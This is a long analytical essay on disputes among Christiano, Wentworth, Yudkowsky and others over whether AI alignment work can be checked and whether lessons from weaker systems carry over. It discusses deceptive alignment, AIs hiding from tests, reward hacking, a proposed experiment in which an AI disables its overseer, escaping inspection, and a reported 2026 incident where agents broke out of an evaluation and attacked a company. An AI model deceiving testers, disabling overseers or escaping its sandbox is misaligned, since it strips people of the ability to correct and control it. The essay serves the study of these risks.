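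But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even if someone proved that P and NP differ, we still wouldn't know how many of the problems people care about are in NP, and Wentworth argues that most of them aren't. To express his choice of refrigerator as an NP problem, he would need a formula that was true only for the best one, and he couldn't write it even with a perfect simulation of himself. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best, he still couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right.

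Another reader explained why complexity theory doesn't help. Counting all the combinations that open the lock is probably outside NP, but anyone can describe an exact method. Trying them all and keeping count would work, though it would take too long. Choosing Wentworth's refrigerator is different because nobody can describe a method for doing it, however much computing power they have. If someone could write a formula that quickly scored any refrigerator for him, choosing would be easy too, because they could score every model on sale and take the highest.

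People sometimes also lack the information they need to check work. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that nobody can test repeatedly, and it fails if any part is bad. After it fails, the person who made one connector can't tell whether that connector caused the failure, and more computing power wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

### How Christiano's side received the map

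Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, wrote that he didn't think Wentworth's description was "accurate at all". When someone asked what he meant, he said that the post described Christiano's views badly and, separately, that checking is typically easier than producing, which he thought was important for understanding AI risk.

According to another comment, apparently also by Xu, Christiano doesn't think checking is generally easy or delegation is fundamentally reliable. The commenter says, for example, that Christiano is good at hiring because he thinks it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job.

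Rohin Shah wrote that he and Christiano claim that checking work is easier than producing it, and that Wentworth had responded to "a completely different claim", that checking is easy. Shah said he didn't care whether his refrigerator had hidden faults unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. He said he and Christiano might be fooling themselves about the source of their intuitions, but he didn't think the ease of checking mattered much to his views.

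Shah had other reasons for the conclusions Wentworth traced to it. He thinks large organizations often do better than small ones because he has seen them do so, and he considers human bureaucracies a poor guide to groups of AIs. His case for giving alignment work to AI starts from gradual progress and the expectation that new problems will appear as AI improves. Suppose people have AIs twice as smart as themselves and must align AIs four times as smart:

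1. If the first AIs are misaligned, more research by people alone is unlikely to change much.
2. If the first AIs are aligned, people have better odds with their help than without it.

Shah concludes that people should use the AIs in either case. This follows if, as he assumes, someone will build the stronger AI whatever happens. If people could stop, they would want to know which case they were in, because misaligned AIs might convince them that it was safe to continue. Shah acknowledges that the difficulty of checking affects whether to work on slowing AI down.

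Christiano didn't reply, as one critic of the post noted. We can't infer much from this about whether he agreed, because another commenter said he had stopped discussing AI safety publicly when he took a job in the US government. But without his agreement, the description doesn't meet the requirement that both sides accept it, and the two people who answered for his side rejected it.

### What Christiano had said in 2022

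Christiano and Wentworth had discussed the question directly two years earlier. Jan Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) proposed building an AI that was just aligned and capable enough to help align its successors. Leike, then at OpenAI, thought it was often easier to evaluate an idea than to come up with one.

Christiano wrote in the comments that help from weak AI was a significant part of his optimism. He said it could fail if AI was better at causing trouble than at alignment, or if people struggled to oversee the work because they couldn't tell what counted as progress. He considered getting good alignment research out of early AI about as important as doing the research directly.

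Wentworth objected that if people select for proposals that look good to a reviewer, they also select for proposals that fool the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. Wentworth said that in such cases, evaluating a proposal isn't easier than generating one.

Christiano answered that whether checking is easier depends on the field. He said that in mathematics, and often in physics and computer science, recognizing a good result is much easier than finding one, but that the difference may be small in fields that rest on complicated judgments. He placed alignment "somewhere in the middle", which is far from the belief Wentworth later attributed to him.

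Wentworth thought checking is easier in some fields than others because people in those fields have found precise and robust definitions of the things they study. He thought alignment doesn't have such definitions yet, and he described finding them as the purpose of foundational research on agency, which is close to MIRI's original case for theory. Christiano replied that people can also recognize a good definition much more easily than invent one.

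Another participant illustrated the worry with hypothetical numbers. If 2^200 possible documents look like promising alignment proposals and 2^100 of those are correct, an AI that chose among them at random would be right about once in 10^30 attempts. Christiano objected that this kind of argument applies equally to people, since nearly every document a person could write that looked like good alignment work would also be wrong. He thought we could learn more by imagining that we had given the job to a sociopathic human. Wentworth answered that people can observe their own reasoning and trust the process, whereas an AI may think so differently that it would find a humanlike explanation easier to fake than to follow.

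Christiano agreed that fooling the judge is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. But he expected good work to quickly become the easier way to pass once informed critics had time to look for holes.

Another participant doubted that checking is easier, citing cryptography, where people often trust informal arguments with hidden flaws. Cryptographers may have spent ten times as much effort learning how to recognize a secure cipher as they spent designing AES, a standard one, and they still can't prove that AES is secure. Christiano thought recognizing good ciphers was clearly easier than designing them. Both can be right, because learning to check may take more effort than any single design and then make every later check easier. But a field that hasn't yet learned to check has to put in that effort first, and alignment may be in that position.

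At the end, Christiano said that people's ability to evaluate claims about alignment "absolutely determines" whether delegating the work is easier than doing it themselves. He rejected the view that people must be almost perfect at evaluation before it becomes easier than generation. Wentworth said this sounded like a crux.

This exchange partly supports Wentworth's later account of the disagreement. He was right that evaluation was important to Christiano's case for delegation, more so than Shah's reply suggests, but he overstated Christiano's belief about it. It would be fairer to say that Christiano thinks people can become good enough at checking alignment work for delegation to help, while Wentworth thinks they probably can't unless the field first finds better concepts.

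### One property that nobody can check

Xu accused Wentworth of defending a modest claim, that some properties are hard to check, while relying on a much stronger one, that most or all important properties are. Wentworth denied needing the stronger claim. If even one property is necessary for people to survive and hard to check, he said, it prevents them from outsourcing the alignment of that system. He gave three candidates:

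- whether the AI is engaged in strategic deception;
- whether it builds another AI;
- whether its concepts of "human" and "dead" continue to match ours in new situations.

The reply is sound but limited, and it doesn't depend on chairs or refrigerators. A buyer can live with a bad refrigerator, so faults in household goods show that people miss things, but not that they would miss something fatal. The narrower argument also no longer explains why Wentworth and Christiano disagree about markets and large organizations, so it leaves out much of the original delta.

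Xu answered that an imperfect check still provides evidence. People who catch simple forms of deception can learn about more complicated forms, change the training, or stop making such AIs until they understand more. Suppose a training method has a 20% chance of producing a dangerously deceptive AI, and tests catch 80% of deceptive AIs without ever flagging a safe one. An AI that passes has about a 5% chance of being deceptive. If training also teaches deceptive AIs to hide from the tests, so that the tests catch only 20% of them, that chance rises to about 17%.

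With these invented figures, partial checking is useful because a 5% chance of catastrophe is much better than 20%. It might still not satisfy Wentworth, because few people would call 5% safe. The figures also depend on the builders discarding an AI that fails instead of training it until it passes.

Another participant guessed that Xu saw a better than 30% chance that people could avoid strategic deception by selecting against the kinds they can detect, and that Wentworth put the chance below 5%. Xu replied that the chance was pretty low because current understanding was so limited. The participant concluded that the ease of checking wasn't the main difference after all. Xu seemed to be counting on companies to stop when they saw clear deception, but the participant expected many of them to deploy the AI anyway. This is the same dispute that Shah and Yudkowsky had about whether people will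 coordinate.

### Help for the judge

People can use AI to help them check an AI's work. Leike thought it unlikely that unaided people could reject every bad alignment proposal. He was more optimistic about the weaker claim that people with AI assistance could evaluate proposals better than they could produce them. One method of assistance is debate, in which one AI argues for an answer, another looks for flaws, and a person decides which is right.

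Leike also pointed out that a judge doesn't need to accept all the good work. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals and 10 are good. A judge who accepts half of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones accepts about 15, of which only a third are good. If a stricter judge accepts one of the good ones and one in 10,000 of the bad ones, an accepted proposal has about a 91% chance of being good. The stricter judge rejects nine good proposals, but the AI can write more. This works only if the AI doesn't learn which faults the judge tends to miss.

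Nobody in the 2022 discussion knew how well assistance would work or how soon an AI would learn to exploit it. A commenter on Wentworth's later post noted that the closest thing to AIs debating alignment was people debating it. Wentworth and Christiano had both seen many such debates and knew that they rarely produced agreement. The commenter supposed that Christiano expected better debaters to do better. If so, Christiano and Wentworth disagreed about what happens as the debaters become superhuman.

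### Mathematics that a computer can check

Mathematics should be the best case for Christiano's view that checking work is easier than doing it. Even there, research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Lean, a programming language for proofs, can remove much of that work because a computer checks that each step follows.

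On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but worried about serious errors in those without a Lean version.

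A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. The model had produced far more than people could quickly check without a computer.

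The Lean proofs changed what people had to read, but they didn't make the mathematics easy to understand. One of them was for the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimization problems, computers can't efficiently find even slightly better approximate answers than known methods do. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) said the Lean version made him pretty sure that the proof was correct, though apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, found much of the manuscript unclear.

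A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, although the expression is 1 there. When they asked for this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The computer accepted that proof, but this did not show whether the original argument was right.

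OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. On those figures, checking took about a fifth as long as finding the proof. But Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the written proof and its formalization in Lean. One written estimate uses four extra derivatives (rates of change) where the closest Lean version needs five, so the Lean version establishes something weaker. The researchers did not claim that the written proof was wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

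ChatGPT also helped with this check by finding the mismatch between four and five derivatives. It took under three and a half minutes, after its users told it which lemma they suspected. That is encouraging for assisted judging, but confirming a suspicion is easier than finding a fault nobody has thought of. A version of ChatGPT had corrected the false proof when its users asked for a translation, so the same kind of system that helps a judge can also give a misleading impression.

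The clearest example of people checking something they don't fully understand came in November, when OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the right problem. They said they were satisfied, though they did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

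This supports Christiano's comparison claim in a field where people can state exactly what they want. The physicists could leave the steps to a computer because they could judge whether the code stated the right problem. No one has an equivalent statement of the alignment problem. Someone could use Lean to check a proof that an AI never enters a forbidden state, but a person would still have to decide whether the list of forbidden states covered everything that could go wrong, which is the same difficulty as in Wentworth's proof about the refrigerator.

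Some readers of Wentworth's post hoped that much of alignment would be mathematics. One said he would be comfortable overseeing a team of AIs working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and thought solving alignment might be much like that. An engineer with 45 years of experience replied that his designs hardly ever behave as he expects in the real world, and that the first decisive attempt to align a superintelligence has to work.

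*Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes starting with the parts of alignment that people can check through experiments or formal methods, and using the results to help automate the more conceptual work. Chen and colleagues' agents succeeded on problems that can be checked by experiment. Wentworth thinks the conceptual work includes finding out what to check. If so, the plan depends on whether progress on the checkable parts makes that easier.

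## Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones

Experiments can show whether a safety method works on current AI, but not directly whether it will work on an AI able to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much people can find out beforehand.

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points about why he expects AI to kill everyone. Christiano replied the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, most of them stated without argument.

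Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that there will be a "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI that would kill everyone if it were misaligned, and that people have to get alignment right on that try. Christiano's first disagreement is with the further claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He accused Yudkowsky of equivocating between the two claims. Yudkowsky did write that people could gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, so the dispute is about how useful that information will be.

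### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out one decisive task and had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks people could solve alignment with a century and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky compares alignment to an episode in the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a complicated function, the sigmoid, to set how strongly each unit responds to its input. Researchers later found that a much simpler rule, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, works far better. Yudkowsky expects alignment to have simple, robust solutions too, but he doesn't expect people to find them before the first critical try.

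His reasons for distrusting earlier experience run roughly as follows:

1. People can't train an AI by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so they have to train it while it is too weak to do great harm.
2. The good behavior they train then has to carry over to very different conditions, because a more intelligent AI has options and ways of thinking that the weaker one lacked.
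3. Many problems won't appear in weaker systems, and some that people thought they had fixed will come back.
4. An AI's abilities carry over to new conditions better than its alignment does.
5. Ability may rise quickly, so many problems may appear at about the same time.

He concludes that methods that worked on weaker systems will probably fail on the first critical try.

Step 4 relies on a difference between beliefs and goals. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that matches what the trainers want only in the cases they tested, because the AI makes no mistakes in those cases. Yudkowsky also thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that works almost everywhere, and that alignment has no such core. He compares training an AI to accept shutdown with training a calculator to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. People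 might manage it for familiar sums, but he expects the exception to fail on new ones.

His evidence for step 5 is human history. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, and people kept leaving many descendants long after they took up farming. Then they developed modern technology, including contraception, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, and many of the things that had tied human behavior to reproduction stopped working at the same time.

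For step 3, his main example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive the people testing it. He supposed that this problem appears roughly halfway through the order in which alignment problems naturally arise. If so, about half of the problems first appear when an AI may already be deceiving its testers.

Researchers could deliberately try to produce the later problems early. Yudkowsky thought this would help only if they forecast all the problems, reproduced them in weaker systems, and found solutions that still worked on the real problems. Suppose ten problems come after deception, and researchers have an independent 90% chance of dealing with each in this way. They would have only about a 35% chance of dealing with all ten. To have a 90% chance overall, they would need about a 99% chance on each.

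Some problems may have no real equivalent in a weak AI. An AI that could kill and replace its programmers has an option that no earlier AI had. Researchers can build a toy version of this situation and train an AI not to take the option, but Yudkowsky would expect such training to produce local patches that would break in a superintelligence, because it would think very differently.

### Christiano's argument

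Christiano's case is spread across several of his disagreements. Put together, it is this:

1. Nobody has to train a weak AI and then hope that its behavior survives a leap to high intelligence. People can keep training it while its intelligence gradually increases.
2. Companies train AI to do impressive things, so training selects strongly against an AI that hides what it can do. Before an AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, people will have seen one do something slightly less impressive.
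3. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding networks that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions that they can't yet answer. They can use all of these to measure progress.
4. They can also study deception in advance.

He concludes that people can do much of the scientific work by ordinary trial and error before the critical try.

Christiano also answered the point about deception hiding later problems. He argued that if people fail to solve deception, they die whatever they know about the other problems, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the others. So he didn't think the order in which problems appear had much effect on the chance of success. In the example with ten later problems, people wouldn't need to foresee all ten if an honest AI let them see each one as it came up.

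This is a good answer for problems that a weaker AI has but conceals. It doesn't cover a problem that begins only when the AI could really take over, because an honest AI has nothing to reveal until then.

Christiano also thought Yudkowsky treated objections to one version of a method as objections to every version. In his view, someone who claims that a line of research will fail has to show that future researchers won't find any version that works. For the same reason, he considered MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility only weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable.

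Christiano concedes a lot to Yudkowsky, however. He thinks an AI will learn an accurate model of the world more robustly than a habit such as trying to help people, which is close to Yudkowsky's step 4. He sees a good chance that a catastrophe would be an abrupt coup that people would have little opportunity to resist. He also agrees that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures in the market won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

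### Whether it is a crux

In the comments on his list, Christiano put the risk of people losing control of the future in this way at more like 20% than 99.99%. He calls it "incredibly hard" to solve a scientific problem without learning from experiments and failures. If he came to believe that people can learn almost nothing from weaker systems, his estimate would presumably rise a lot, so the question looks like a crux for him.

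Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over is only partly a crux for Yudkowsky. He wrote that practically all of the real danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try, so he would become much more hopeful if earlier attempts were an adequate substitute. But he also believes there is a time limit, because he estimates that five other groups will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He thought humanity would still be in danger if it had unlimited safe retries but limited time, or unlimited time but only one try, and he considers either danger terrible by historical standards. If someone persuaded him that lessons from weaker systems carry over, he would therefore still see a serious danger in the time limit.

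### How much a passed test proves

Suppose people give a safety method a 50% chance of working on systems up to a dangerous level of ability. A method that works that far will pass every test on weaker systems, but one that doesn't might pass them too. How much people learn from a pass depends on how often methods that eventually fail also fail a test on weaker systems.

| Share of bad methods that fail an early test | Chance that a method that passes is good |
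|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% |

These numbers are invented, but most of the dispute is about which row is closest to reality. Yudkowsky's five steps are reasons to expect a row near the top, where good and bad methods look the same until it is too late, while Christiano's arguments favor a row near the bottom.

The starting estimate also matters. If people initially give a method a 5% chance of working, and early tests catch 90% of bad methods, a pass raises that chance to 34%. Two people could therefore agree on how informative the tests are and still disagree about whether to trust a method that passed. Christiano thinks nobody knows how hard alignment is, because society has put very little effort into it, while Yudkowsky is almost certain from the start that any method people now have will fail.

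One commenter on Christiano's list took a position between the two: even if people were as competent as possible and learned everything that experiments could teach, they might still meet an occasional fatal surprise once they were running dangerous systems. The overall risk would then depend heavily on how long they had to keep running them. If each year brought an independent 2% chance of a fatal surprise, people would have about a 90% chance of surviving five years but only about a 36% chance of surviving fifty.

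Other readers questioned Christiano's premises. One pointed out that AI might start to learn while in use, not only in training. Its ability could then rise outside the process that is supposed to keep it aligned, which would weaken his first step. Another objected to the second step, arguing that if companies train an AI on a subject with plenty of data and then use it on one with very little, the AI could do badly at the second subject on purpose, and training would have had little chance to select against that.

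### What Christiano expected researchers to see

Christiano was more specific in December 2022, when he debated Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture on Slack. They discussed reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by a method its trainers didn't want, and deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training only so that it can pursue its own aims later.

Christiano thought people could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory in advance. He also expected that they could measure whether their remedies worked, in a way that should carry over to an AI capable of a coup. He put the chance of doing the same for deceptive alignment at more than 50%, assuming it turned out to be a problem at all. His estimate allows for a nearly even chance that the most dangerous kind of failure would arrive before anyone had studied it properly.

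Christiano thought most plausible safety methods offered better feedback than this, because people can test what each method relies on. If a method relies on people understanding an AI's internal workings, they can test their understanding on a model that isn't yet dangerous. If it relies on an AI being unable to tell a test from real use, they can check whether the AI can tell. He advised looking for methods that have no particular reason to break at the moment AI becomes catastrophic.

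This is probably his best answer to Yudkowsky. A method that relies on the AI being too weak to fight back will pass every test until the AI is strong enough, so its tests belong in the top row of the table. People can learn more from testing a method that depends on their understanding a network, because it may fail on a network of any size.

Alfour thought the moment of failure was hard to avoid. In real use, an AI will have tools, such as a place on the internet to keep notes, and it may come to store much of its knowledge there, where researchers who examine only the neural network won't find it. Christiano asked whether Alfour expected AIs to learn to escape inspection at around the same time as the catastrophe. Alfour replied that he expected the escape from inspection to cause the catastrophe.

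They agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Christiano accepted in principle that an AI combined with something as simple as pencil and paper can think in ways that the AI alone can't. Such a combination could deliberately take power from everyone even if nothing inside the AI represented that plan. He broadly agreed that the usual training and inspection methods wouldn't help with this risk. But he asked why the people judging an AI's plans would fail to notice that the plans led to an uncontrollable larger system. If they did fail, he thought their judgment was the original problem.

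Christiano described one experiment that he thought would persuade the leading AI companies:

1. Researchers give an AI a way to cheat for a higher reward, and an overseer who corrects it whenever it tries.
2. They make the AI more capable, until it could disable the overseer.
3. They watch for an AI that behaves well until that point and then disables the overseer, without ever having made a failed attempt.

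This would be a small version of the situation that Yudkowsky says people can't study until it is too late. Christiano named three ways it might still not help. People might see the danger but be unable to fix or measure it, and so get only a short delay. Deceptive alignment might occur without any similar warning in the laboratory. Or a remedy based on human judges might work only up to human ability. He thought the last possibility was especially serious for language models, since they learn what human oversight is like from their training text.

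He expected concern about the risk to delay AI development by three to six months if the signs were significant but subtle, and by one to two years in the median case where things looked bad. Alfour doubted that such warnings would have much effect. He thought bad behavior in a laboratory wouldn't persuade people, and that an AI in the real world wouldn't try anything until it expected to succeed.

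If researchers ran this experiment and saw the sudden change, the result would fit both men's views, because Yudkowsky expects such changes and Christiano expects people to be able to produce them. They would still disagree about whether a remedy found in the small version would keep working as the AI becomes more capable. Christiano needs it to keep working, and Yudkowsky expects it to fail.

### Other people's lists

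AI Impacts interviewed Christiano in 2019 and noted in its summary that many of his disagreements with MIRI were messy and that nobody had made them precise. His 2022 list is the fullest attempt by either side to do so, but it is one side's account. He describes Yudkowsky's arguments as sloppy and overconfident, and doubts that Yudkowsky could pass an Ideological Turing Test for the people who disagree with him. Three outside responses help show which parts of the list reflect more than Christiano's own view.

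The most independent one came from a mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment research. The student had privately written down disagreements with *AGI Ruin* when it came out, and later compared them with Christiano's. Eleven points were on both lists, including the "first critical try", the chance to study deception before AI is good at it, and the weakness of Yudkowsky's reasoning about how training carries over to new conditions. The student mentioned three more that were not on Christiano's list.

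Chance could explain much of this overlap. If Christiano had picked 27 of Yudkowsky's 43 points at random and the student had picked 14, they would have shared about nine. The comparison is rough, because Christiano's disagreements don't match Yudkowsky's points one for one. Christiano and the student also gave similar reasons, which is better evidence that they agreed. In discussing the first critical try, for example, both said that Yudkowsky underrated what people can learn from tries that aren't critical.

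The student also thought, contrary to both men, that many commercial uses of AI might depend on solving alignment problems, since nobody can sell a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. If so, the market would force companies to deal with some failures early, which Christiano doubts.

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team also went through Yudkowsky's points. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, from August 2022, names nine of the points as those with the most agreement, four as those with the most disagreement, and 16 as the most controversial. The team members also left anonymous comments, though not everyone commented on every point:

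| Yudkowsky's claim | Comments |
|---|---|
| People must get alignment right on the first critical try | Four mostly agreed, and two of them called the claim misleading |
| Alignment must carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones | One disagreed |
| High intelligence is a drastic change from lower intelligence | One mostly disagreed |
| Many problems won't appear at safe levels | One mostly agreed, one wasn't sure, one mostly disagreed |
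| Some problems appear only in dangerous conditions | Two mostly agreed, but thought people could study similar problems safely |
| Fast gains may break many safeguards at once | One agreed, two mostly agreed, one found it unclear |

The pattern matches Christiano's position fairly closely. These researchers accepted that the final test would be unforgiving but thought they could prepare for it. However, the survey isn't independent of his list, because the two researchers who called the first claim misleading referred readers to his first disagreement.

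The team also thought it should have collected two scores for each claim instead of one, because people often agreed with a claim as Yudkowsky stated it but disagreed about how much danger it implied. High agreement with his points is therefore weak evidence that many people share his conclusion.

The team drew seven cruxes from the most controversial points. Three affect how much people can learn in time: whether AI will become useful for alignment or cooperation before it becomes capable of advanced deception, whether its abilities will increase smoothly, and whether people will know how capable their models are. The other four are how powerful a plan has to be to save the world, how hard global cooperation is, how strongly AI tends towards consequentialism, and how much aligned AI costs compared with unaligned AI.

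### Prosers and Poets

In December 2023, a researcher who leans towards Yudkowsky's side reviewed Christiano's list and divided the field into "Prosers" and "Poets". Prosers want to reproduce problems in the laboratory and improve their solutions step by step. Their name comes from "prosaic alignment", which means aligning AI built with ordinary machine learning. Poets want to solve problems on paper before they appear in existing AI. The reviewer chose silly names to discourage people from treating the groups as rival teams, and acknowledged that hardly anyone belongs wholly to one.

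The reviewer traced Christiano's disagreements to three sources: the speed of takeoff, attitudes to prosaic alignment, and what kinds of argument people should accept. The question of what experiments can teach falls mostly under the second. The reviewer agreed that experiments are valuable, but thought they are most so when researchers have a theory to help them interpret the results and extend them to new cases. Nobody has a good theory of when a trained network's behavior will carry over to new conditions. The reviewer expected people to learn something about this as they built more powerful systems, but not enough in time unless they stopped building them.

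The review also defends a general argument by Yudkowsky that it says Christiano left unanswered. If engineers overlook something important in a rocket, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel than expected. When people aim at a narrow target, the things they don't know mostly make success less likely. So even if Christiano is right that the field understands very little about how training carries over, that isn't a reason for moderate odds.

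The argument is good for a single launch but weaker if engineers can launch many small rockets first, because each explosion reveals something they had overlooked. Whether the comparison helps Yudkowsky depends on how much the small rockets resemble the large one, which was the original question.

The reviewer also answered Christiano's comparison of training with selective breeding. People bred for friendliness might learn to cheat on whatever test the breeders used. Breeders could also start from friendly people who already exist, whereas nobody has seen an aligned superhuman AI. Putting the smartest of the friendly people in charge, as Christiano imagined, would partly guard against cheating, but they would still have to recognize which people were really friendly. His comparison therefore assumes that early tests are reliable and can't be used to show it.

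Yudkowsky evidently replied to the review to reject its description of him. He said he didn't think people could solve the problem by adjusting weak systems and hoping the results carried over to dangerous ones, but he didn't expect solutions on paper to work either. He wanted humanity to "back off and augment intelligence before proceeding", meaning that people should make themselves more intelligent first. The reviewer changed the text to call him only a "sort-of Poet".

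By this point, Yudkowsky distrusted both experiments and theory, although much of the earlier debate about agent foundations encourages the assumption that someone who distrusts experiments must trust theory. Convincing him that theory is hopeless therefore might not move him any closer to Christiano. To do that, someone would have to convince him that weaker systems are a good guide to stronger ones.

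### Evidence from weaker systems

By 2026, researchers were doing some of what Christiano had predicted. In tests by Chen and colleagues, AI agents found ways to reduce ten known alignment failures in small models, which supports Christiano's claim that people can deliberately produce and study failures.

Yudkowsky never denied that people could do this for some failures. Of his three conditions, Chen and colleagues' experiment bears mainly on reproducing failures and treating them in the laboratory. Because the failures were already known, the experiment provides little evidence about whether anyone can forecast the rest. Moving from one test of a small model to another is also a much smaller step than moving from a harmless AI to a dangerous one.

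The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to count as evidence for either side. Christiano's side can point out that it was a serious failure that people survived and could study. The agents' apparent interest in how the evaluation was scored also resembles the reward hacking that Christiano expected to appear early. Yudkowsky's side can point out that the people running the evaluation did not learn that its isolation had failed until the agents had attacked a real company, and that with a sufficiently capable AI this would have been too late.

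Both readings are reasonable because neither man had said beforehand how many failures of this kind to expect, or how well people would anticipate them. Christiano complained in 2022 that many of Yudkowsky's predictions "only kick in at some later point", so nobody could check them against events. Christiano's own claim is also hard to refute with a single incident, because any failure people survive can count as a lesson.

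A fairer test would follow safety methods across several generations of AI. Before each new generation, researchers would record which methods they expected to keep working and which warning signs they had seen. They would then apply the methods to the new models and check whether the ones that failed had shown signs of trouble in an earlier generation. If most had, the result would match the lower rows of the table, and people would have better reason to trust a method that kept passing. If most had looked sound until the generation in which they failed, Yudkowsky's warning would be much more convincing.

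The most informative generations would be those where AI first gained an ability that could defeat a safeguard, such as recognizing a test or disabling an overseer. If methods kept working through several such changes, that would be evidence for Christiano even by the standards of *AGI Ruin*, which treats high intelligence as a drastic change because it opens new options. Yudkowsky could still answer that the change to an AI that can defeat everyone is different from all the earlier ones, and no result from a weaker system would prove him wrong.

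## What the methods of resolving the dispute achieved

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree both about AI and about which observations should change anyone's mind about it. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, thought the second kind of disagreement was typical of young sciences.

### A field without a paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn described a paradigm as an achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that gives scientists shared problems and an example of what a solution looks like. They can then do "normal science", solving puzzles without arguing about foundations. A pre-paradigmatic field has no such achievement, so rival schools pick their own facts and methods, and each writer has to start from the beginning. One of Kuhn's examples was optics before Newton, when several schools explained light in different ways and wrote as much about one another as about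 nature.

During the dispute, alignment researchers disagreed about whether they were all working on the same problem. One compared Yudkowsky to someone who is worried about ageing while everyone around him proposes treatments for cancer. Another answered that Christiano was working on the core problem too, and that people who study ageing also use ordinary methods.

MIRI and Christiano also had no agreed method. In the closing discussion that MIRI held on LessWrong in March 2022, Christiano said it was hard to expand the field quickly because researchers lacked "a good idea what's going on" and had no straightforward test case.

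Someone in that discussion asked what a future textbook on building AGI would contain, and where it would put logical induction, MIRI's method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. The question was revealing because mature sciences teach their paradigms from textbooks. One participant put logical induction in the second chapter, Ngo expected a sidebar, Christiano thought it would get little attention outside specialized discussions, and Shah left it out.

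Calling a field pre-paradigmatic can become an excuse for a lack of progress. Kuhn could apply the idea to early optics because he knew that Newton came next. People working in a field cannot tell whether it will ever find a paradigm, so they can keep using the label no matter how much they fail.

But people can check whether a field is leaving this stage. Shah said in 2022 that newcomers could do normal science if they often talked to someone who had a paradigm in their head. He hoped that within a few years they could do it from written material alone. By 2026, part of the field met this standard, since the AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested could start from published research and have their results scored. The questions that divide MIRI from Christiano don't meet it, because there is no published way to score an argument about whether a safety method will keep working in a much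 stronger AI. The label may explain why the two sides haven't agreed on an answer, but both should still say what would count as one.

### Five methods compared

People tried to resolve the dispute in five main ways:

| Method | What it produced | What it is good for | How it failed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | The background to Taylor's map and Zhu's FAQ | Correcting misreadings quickly | Left outsiders little to check |
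| Written summary by an outsider | Zhu's FAQ, Alexander's articles, Wentworth's deltas | Reaching more readers, and giving the people described a text to correct | Was usually reliable about only one side, and sometimes neither |
| Moderated live dialogue | The 2021 transcripts | Showing how each person answers objections | Used up much of its time on finding the disagreement |
| Bet | One settled prediction, about the mathematics olympiad | Preventing people from reinterpreting their views afterwards | Tested something neither man's main conclusion depended on |
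| Point-by-point list | Yudkowsky's 43 points and Christiano's reply | Covering many claims, which others can then mark one by one | Didn't show which points mattered most |

Combining two of these methods produced the most reliable descriptions, as when Christiano corrected Zhu's drafts and Yudkowsky corrected Shah's. Wentworth published his description first, and Christiano's side then rejected it.

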